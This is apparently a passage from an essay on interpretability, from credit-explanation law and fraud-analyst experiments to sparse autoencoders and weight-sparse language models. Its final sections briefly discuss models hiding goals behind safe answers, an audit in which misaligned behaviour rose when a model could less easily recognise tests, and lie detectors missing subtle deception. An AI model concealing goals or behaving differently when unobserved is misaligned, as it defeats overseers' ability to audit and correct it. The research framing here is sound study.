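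The tree was not the only model with this problem. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain* describes a new model that used the tree's three measurements plus age and gender. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it but only 0.60 in another group, which is not significantly better than chance. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, tested 22 models on 411 patients in London. Thirteen were point scores and the rest were logistic regressions, both types that people usually call interpretable. None was consistently more useful than the patient's age alone for predicting death or oxygen level alone for predicting deterioration.

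The London result favours simplicity in one way, because one feature did as well as any of the models. But no one could have learned that by reading the models. Their developers often gave little guidance on using them. According to *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review of early models, the papers behind eight models for predicting death did not clearly describe when to use them, for which patients, or how far ahead they predicted.

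### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Neither medical case involved measuring whether professionals make better decisions when they can see inside a model. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) measured something close to this in *How can I choose an explainer?*, with three professional fraud analysts who review payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model, a variant of a random forest, gives each payment a risk score. The system approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and leaves the uncertain ones to the analysts.

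The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction details alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged 900 with the score and a list of the six features that had influenced it most. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a similar tool for tree-based models, each produced a third of these lists. Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more realistic. They used the true fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also added two placebos, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.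 Analysts judged 500 payments in each of the seven conditions.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
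| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

The "revenue lost" column shows why the choice of measure matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and further fraud. Blocking an honest $100 order costs about $80, since the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. Approving an honest order is worth $400, counting the customer's future purchases.

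Suppose analysts review 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of which are fraudulent. The retailer could earn at most 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analysts block 10 honest orders and miss 8 frauds, they are 82% accurate and lose $800 + $2,400 = $3,200, or 9.4% of that maximum. Approving every order would be 85% accurate but would lose $4,500, or 13.2%. A retailer that judged its analysts by accuracy would therefore dismiss them, even though they save it $1,300.

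In the second experiment, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Adding explanations improved none of these results and slowed the analysts down, significantly for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The times include ten minutes for each case passed to a senior colleague. The analysts did about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations, so they probably got little from the explanations' content.

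But the analysts were sure of more of their decisions when they had LIME, 36% compared with 24% when they saw only the details and the score. They still passed on about as many cases as before. If a company had asked them whether the explanations helped, their answers might have led it to buy the software.

The two experiments seem to differ less on explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusions drastically different from those of the first experiment. In that experiment, Jesus and colleagues found higher accuracy with explanations than with the score alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. The experiments do conflict over the score, which lowered accuracy in the first (*p* = 0.08) and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be fairly rare may have judged badly when half of the payments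 were fraudulent. But they changed several things at once, so no one can tell which change mattered most.

Both experiments tested only three analysts, which is a very small sample even if they make thousands of decisions. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In the second experiment, for example, SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, and the analysts may have learned to ignore the lists by the time they saw the placebos.

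The model was the same forest throughout, so these results provide no evidence about whether a small model would have helped. They count against the idea that explaining a large model's scores improves decisions about fraud, at least with these three tools. The tools also disagreed in the first experiment, where LIME and TreeInterpreter had on average only 23.5% of their features in common when they explained the same score. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for other information, such as how the highlighted features compared with their past decisions.

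Experiments like these are rare. Amarasinghe and colleagues refer to a "handful" and discuss two earlier ones. One is the study by Jesus and colleagues. In the other, five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They did better with the system than without it, but none of them saw the prediction without an explanation, so the explanations may have added nothing. The two studies tested eight professionals in total. The 33 studies that Haag combined were not limited to professionals doing their own jobs.

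### One model, several users in public services

The analysts' request for different information fits an earlier argument by some of the same researchers. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) draw on their work on more than a hundred projects with governments and charities. They complain that researchers develop explanation methods for a general goal such as transparency, without deciding who will use them and for what. They identify five uses: finding errors in a model, persuading officials to adopt it, deciding whether to act on a prediction, choosing what action to take, and helping the people affected to improve or contest their result.

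Their main example is a system that some police departments use to find officers at risk of an "adverse incident", such as unjustified use of force. It ranks officers by risk, and the department offers counselling, training or a change of duties to as many as it can afford. As in Zednik's loan example, different people need to know different things about this one model:

- **The developer** needs to find errors in how the model works. Suppose the training data include the final ruling on each incident, which investigators reach long afterwards. The model will look very accurate in tests and fail in use, because no ruling exists yet when it has to make a prediction. A list of the features that matter most to the model would reveal this.
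- **The supervisor** who chooses an intervention needs the factors behind one officer's score. If the score is high because the officer keeps getting sent to stressful incidents, a change of duties may help more than training.
- **The officer** needs to know which records the score relied on, in order to dispute any that are wrong, and what they could do to lower it.

The supervisor's task is the riskiest of the three because it requires a guess about causes. The model may use stressful incidents only because they are common in districts where complaints are also common. Then a change of duties could lower the officer's score without making an incident less likely. The asthma case has the same problem, and making the model smaller would not solve it. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that explanations are "not truly causal" and want experts in the field to help connect them to interventions.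 They base their five uses on experience and do not test whether explanations help with any of them.

The fraud analysts' task was closest to deciding whether to act on a prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for lead in homes. If 5% of homes have a lead hazard and 30% of the homes a model picks have one, the model is six times better than chance but still wrong about 70% of its picks. An explanation would be valuable if it helped inspectors recognise some of those errors before visiting. The fraud experiments give little reason to expect that a list of six features would do this.

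### Explanation cards

People may draw false conclusions from a true explanation. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank tells her that she would qualify with $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again in two years.

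Her plan assumes two things the bank has not told her, that having more than $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and perhaps earns more. If the bank uses a random forest, either assumption could be false, because such a model can approve one applicant and refuse another whose age, income and savings are only slightly different. The bank's statement would still be true of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has exactly $14,000.

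Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card that states which conclusions it does and does not support. In their example, which uses a model trained on old German credit data, the applicant is advised to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. To write such a card, the provider has to calculate how far each feature can change before the advice fails, so the bank, rather than the applicant, becomes responsible for knowing the explanation's limits.

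The model in that example is a single decision tree, so even a model that people can read may need a card. An applicant would be unlikely to guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving. Someone with the whole tree could discover this by following the other branches, but few applicants have the tree or the patience to do that.

The way the proposal improves on the explanation view also gives some support to the complexity view. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work showing that lists of influential features, such as those from SHAP, are informative only about models that behave simply enough. For a very irregular model, an accurate card might have to include a warning that the advice holds only if nothing else about the applicant changes. Such advice is useless to an applicant who needs two years to save, though the card would at least let her know that. But she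 would be relying on the bank to get the card right, and the card would need to be valid for the model the bank uses in two years.

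## What the law asks for

A law could limit how complex a model may be, require that the people who work with a model can use it properly, or require an explanation for the people it affects. These options roughly match the complexity, task and explanation views. Credit is a good example of which options lawmakers have chosen, because both the EU and the US have rules about explaining credit refusals.

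### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores, had rated her a poor credit risk. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

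Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that judgment, but the city refused because it held that the company had told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

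The Vienna court's expert had said that CK should get the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert also said the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company does not meet this standard by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse it from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

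The refused bank applicant could probably expect something like "with one recent late payment instead of three, you would have had 13 points". A printout of the tree with several thousand nodes would fail, but the path the application followed might pass. The five weights might pass on their own, since the Court objected to *complex* formulas. A small model therefore makes the duty easier to meet, but a bank with a neural network can also meet it if the bank can find a short, true account of the decision. The complete record of a network's calculation, which Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation, would not satisfy the Court.

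Secrecy can sometimes limit what CK sees, but complexity never justifies telling her nothing. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

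### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Many banks leave the final decision to a loan officer, in which case the GDPR right may not apply. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers systems that only advise people. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

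Article 13 is close to the task view, because it specifies an audience and what that audience must be able to do. It sets no limit on the number of parameters. The developer of a large model could try to comply by flagging unusual cases, which helped people in the apartment experiments when visible weights did not. But Article 13 does not itself require an experiment to test whether deployers interpret the output correctly, so a developer might offer a list of influential features as an aid to interpretation, even though such lists had no measurable effect on the fraud analysts' decisions.

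Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system whose use the Act lists, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

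The refused applicant could use Article 86 to ask how much the loan officer relied on the score and what else counted. The wording gives less support to a request for details of how the score was calculated. If the bank bought the model from another company, its answer will depend on what that company disclosed under Article 13, so a developer that discloses little also weakens the applicant's right.

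Developers originally had to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, so its own date may not have moved, but the right it gives covers only high-risk systems and may be hard to use before the rules for those systems apply. Until then, refused applicants in the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

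### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states in its official comment on Regulation B (*Comment for 1002.9*) that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose relevance may be unclear to the applicant, such as "age of automobile".

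But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. Such a notice gives less than CK can require, and applicants may not learn from it what they would have to change.

The comments also let lenders choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. With made-up averages, the two methods give these results for the bank's five-feature score:

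| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 13 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Years in job | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Late payments | −15 | −5 | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Debt | −4 | −8 | none | −6 | none |
| **Total** | **3** | **10** | | **16** | |

The first method attributes the refusal almost entirely to late payments, while the second ranks income first. Both answers are true because the methods compare the applicant with different groups of people, which work much like van Fraassen's contrast classes. So even a model that anyone can read can yield more than one correct list of reasons.

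The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Of all the rules discussed here, this guidance came closest to restricting the model itself. A lender could have used a network of any size for these decisions, but only if it could verify the network's reasons.

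The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It did not single out the document on complex algorithms for criticism, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

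The duty to give reasons remains. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, stressed after the withdrawal that the statutes, regulations and official comments had not changed, and it expects courts to keep using the withdrawn documents' reasoning where they find it persuasive (NCLC, 2025). The agency amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) do not concern this duty. One of them removes provisions that supported liability for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. This change matters more to the auditor than to the applicant because it gives lenders less legal reason to look for such effects.

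*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for the mortgage trade, reports that a new circular in May 2026 repeated the regulator's position on complex algorithms. If the report is correct, lenders again have official guidance on the point, though they must give applicants accurate reasons with or without it.

Some states give customers more rights over their data. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from January 2027 to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose late payments were the bank's own error.

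### Explanations that satisfy the law but are wrong

These rules mostly set standards for the explanation and for how people use the model. Complexity matters legally when it interferes with either. But the company writes the explanation, and the person who receives it usually cannot tell whether it is true.

CK's case shows that this danger is real. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not afford €10 a month. She could tell something was wrong because the two contradicted each other. If the company had sent her a low score and a plausible list of the wrong factors, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Despite the contradiction, the city of Vienna accepted the company's answer.

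An unfaithful explanation breaks the law in both the EU and the US, because it must describe the procedure "actually applied" in the EU and the factors "actually considered or scored" in the US. The weakness is therefore in enforcement. European authorities and courts can inspect a company's secrets, but usually only after someone complains, and more than five years after CK won in Austria, she was still trying to enforce the judgment. In the US, the regulator has said it will enforce less.

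A lender may not even need to lie, because explanation tools can disagree about the same score, as they did in the first fraud experiment. A lender with several tools could use the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons, with little risk of being caught.

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes recent research that raises similar concerns, including a Polish legal scholar's argument that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction". It also mentions a German paper's finding that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. This problem is separate from unfaithfulness, because even a perfectly faithful account of CK's score would not show whether she would have paid her phone bill, and neither would a score she could calculate herself.

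### The case for requiring readable models

Rudin proposes banning black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well. The ban would make false explanations much easier to catch. With the five-feature score, the applicant or a judge can recalculate the result from the file and check whether the stated reasons fit it.

This argument does not depend on the complexity view. Someone who thinks that interpretability depends on the task could still want the law to restrict a model's form, because form is easier to check. Speed limits have a similar justification. They are meant to prevent dangerous driving, and the police can measure speed more easily than danger.

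Such a rule would be harder to write than a speed limit. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to measure a decision tree's size by its number of leaves or by its longest path, and a lender could shorten its rules by combining several conditions into obscure new features. The rule would also have to require disclosure of the model, because a readable model is useless to people who are not allowed to read it, as COMPAS shows. The Court of Justice's case-by-case approach to trade secrets does not guarantee disclosure.

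Someone would also have to decide what "equally well" means. In the pneumonia project, choosing logistic regression over the networks reduced accuracy much more on one dataset than on the other, and a hospital might reasonably accept the smaller loss but not the larger. Lenders that prefer black boxes would have little incentive to look hard for a good readable model, so the rule would probably work only if they had to prove they had tried, or if independent testers could look for one themselves.

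The case for requiring readable models seems strongest when a decision rests on a table of meaningful facts, the decision-maker and the person affected have opposing interests, and few outsiders can check the explanation. Credit and bail decisions fit this description well, but medical imaging fits it poorly because deep networks have a large advantage on images and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. For scans, it is probably better to keep the accurate network and require evidence that doctors make better decisions with it.

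## Research on large language models: full understanding or useful results?

A bank can choose a scoring model simple enough for people to read, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have billions of parameters, and no model small enough to read can do what they do. Judged strictly by complexity, no LLM is interpretable, but researchers have started counting the parts of the explanation instead of the parts of the model. For example, they count the connections in a circuit or the concepts needed to describe the network's internal state at one moment.

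Researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about how much such counts matter. Some want to understand networks completely and see small, exact circuits as progress towards that. Others, whose position is close to the task view, think the field should judge its methods by whether they help with particular problems, such as recognising harmful requests.

### Sparse autoencoders

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread across the whole list. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other if only a few concepts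 are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it works. Apart from a constant, it approximates the activations *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*,

where each *d* is a direction that the SAE has learned, called a feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is. One of their SAEs has 73,728 features for lists of 2,304 numbers, but only between 80 and 320 are active for a typical token, depending on the settings. People, or another LLM, then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. Early SAEs had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, for example.

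Standard training minimises

(squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction) + λ × (*z*₁ + … + *zₘ*).

Suppose activating one more feature with a strength of 0.5 would reduce the squared distance by 0.25. If λ is 0.1, the penalty rises by only 0.05, so the feature is worth including. If λ is 1, the penalty rises by 0.5, so the SAE leaves the feature out. Raising λ therefore shortens the description but makes it miss more of the activations. CORELS makes the same kind of trade-off when it learns a rule list.

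Researchers scored SAEs largely on how well they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 100% for a perfect copy and 0% for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activations.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

An SAE is a post-hoc method, since it describes an already trained network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models to predict Python code, and designed the training to make the models easier to understand. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through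 sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary dense network.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many of the network's parts as it could while keeping performance above a set level. The score was the average number of connections in the circuit that remained. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

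The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another registers which kind it is. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. This circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and the model does badly if the researchers remove only the circuit.

A circuit for closing lists was a better test of whether the researchers understood the model. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. For example, two brackets among 20 tokens might give an average of 0.1, while the same two among 200 tokens would give only 0.01. So the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same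 mistake. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, this explanation is fruitful as well as short.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable LLMs.

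Gao and colleagues' results also show that it matters which parts of a network one counts. When they made a network larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, whereas a count of all parameters would have ranked it as less interpretable. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day of a researcher's time on each, and could explain one of them only partially.

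In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested random samples of non-zero weights rather than only selected circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. An LLM then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight there undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

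| Model | Weights with a rule that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary LLM | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helped, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule. Many of them barely affect the output, and about a quarter of the weights with larger effects did have one. Such a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

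### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. He argues that the same behaviour often fits several explanations. A model may give safe answers because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has other goals and is hiding them. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information that may be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger can watch the program run, and often discovers several false assumptions at once.

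Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. A safety method that has worked so far may fail on a new kind of system without warning if people don't know why it works, because that knowledge is what lets them judge whether it will still work.

Gao thinks the field can measure its progress well enough. Researchers can test whether their description of a feature predicts when it is active, and whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they have devised, so there is plenty of room to improve before anyone needs better tests. Gao points out that a well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new sparse models do tasks he considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is not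 entirely fair, because the older circuit came from a model that was not trained to be easy to explain.

Critics reply that no one can completely understand an LLM, because it has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Gao's side could adopt the weaker goal that someone with enough time can answer any particular question about the model. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to check that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it.

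Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuits is computationally hard in general, and Gao's team often had to remove unnecessary parts by hand. Their success with quotation marks is therefore weak evidence that anyone could do the same for, say, an LLM's legal reasoning.

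### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda and colleagues explain the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. Such tasks include discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Their main example of useful work is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers made the model less able to recognise tests.

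In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two reasons for insisting on such tasks. First, researchers easily fool themselves without an objective test. Second, even true insights are not always useful, so the test should also stand in for something that matters.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had not judged them by sparsity and reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would have been very informative but was never realistic, and no one knew how to interpret a reduction in error that fell short of it. If a new SAE explained 85% of the variance and the old one 80%, the increase did not show whether people understood the LLM better, or what percentage would be enough.

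Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned more by testing SAEs on a classification task: recognising prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear model that takes all of an LLM's activations as inputs. They compared it with linear models that used only a few SAE features. They expected these smaller models to work better under changed conditions, because a few meaningful features should capture the main concepts and leave out accidental patterns in the training data. They tested this on prompts from different datasets, disguised in ways that had not appeared in training.

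The linear probe was almost perfect even under the changed conditions, with an AUC above 0.999. A single SAE feature was not enough to fit the training data, but about 20 were. These features also worked well on new prompts of the same kind but did clearly worse when conditions changed. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

A model with 20 labelled inputs was less reliable than one whose inputs no one could interpret. Smith and colleagues do not know why. The SAEs may not have learned the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. Linear probes also did worse when they used an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAEs had certainly lost some relevant information. Using the original SAEs' reconstructions lowered the probes' AUC by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but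 by nearly 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. The harmless training prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have done well just by detecting question marks. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe too, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose similar flaws. They also tested SAEs with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed conditions, where SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

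The DeepMind team concluded that other methods usually work better than SAEs when researchers know what they are looking for, but that SAEs are good for discovering things no one had thought to look for. The penalty for red sports cars in the imagined organ-allocation algorithm is an example of such a thing.

### Later evidence about the scores

Research published in 2026 supports the team's distrust of reconstruction scores. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs found them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real LLMs, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

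They also compared SAEs on a real LLM with versions in which they had fixed some components at random values. On a measure of how well the features' labels fit, the trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. When the researchers used features to edit what the LLM had stored, the trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73. These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because one of the best random versions could still adjust each direction within a limit. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can stay fairly close to its random starting point and still move a long way towards a useful one.

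Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identify another problem. In many LLMs, a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction. If that direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance, an SAE can explain 99.9% of the variance by reproducing only that direction. Their SAEs for the LLM Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

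The same problem affects which features seem important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each LLM from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected LLMs, an average of at least 43 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no match in another, compared with at most 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing the dominant direction before training fixed most of this, but even then only 44–68% of all features recurred from one SAE to another. Two researchers could therefore describe the same activations with partly different concepts, which is the lack of identifiability that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about.

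### Judging research by the actions it enables

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the whole field should judge its work by practical results. They call research actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. Those purposes might include improving the model's performance, making it safer or judging more accurately when to trust it.

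They rate research on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, meaning how much evidence there is that the action works. Suppose researchers find a circuit that handles age in a bank's model. If they write only that their finding "may contribute to fairer lending", they score low on both. If they specify which component to remove, their proposal is concrete. It is also validated if they remove the component and show that age no longer affects decisions and accuracy has not dropped.

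Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. They think a method for changing an LLM's behaviour should also be tested against writing a better prompt and against fine-tuning (further training on examples), neither of which requires understanding the model's internals. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled LLMs better than interpretability methods did. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a similar test of explanations in the second fraud experiment.

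The proposal is close to the task view. Orgad and colleagues, like Zednik, list audiences with different needs. Developers may want a way to change a behaviour, clinicians an explanation in terms of clinical features, and auditors a summary of the whole system.

The paper's standard is stricter than the task view in one respect, because research must change a decision to meet it. An auditor who confirms that a model works as everyone assumed has learned something, but may not do anything differently. The paper also argues for its standard without testing whether research would progress faster under it. Even researchers who support the goal find it hard to meet. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

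### Objections to the practical approach

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score in tests and miss all subtler deception. They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways in which success on the task could fail to advance the goal, and replace the task when they find one. This is sensible advice, but researchers may still notice the problem too late.

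However, the objection gives no reason to prefer circuit size or explained variance, because these are proxies too. Delisle and Tan's 99.96%, for example, is a high score that means little. A task such as finding a hidden goal at least resembles something that people will need to do.

Some researchers worry more that practical tests will discourage the most important discoveries. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds to Nanda's post with the story of Venetian glassmaking. His argument, as Orgad and colleagues summarise it, is that no one yet knows which techniques will produce useful insights. Others have made the same point about Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how people would use their theories.

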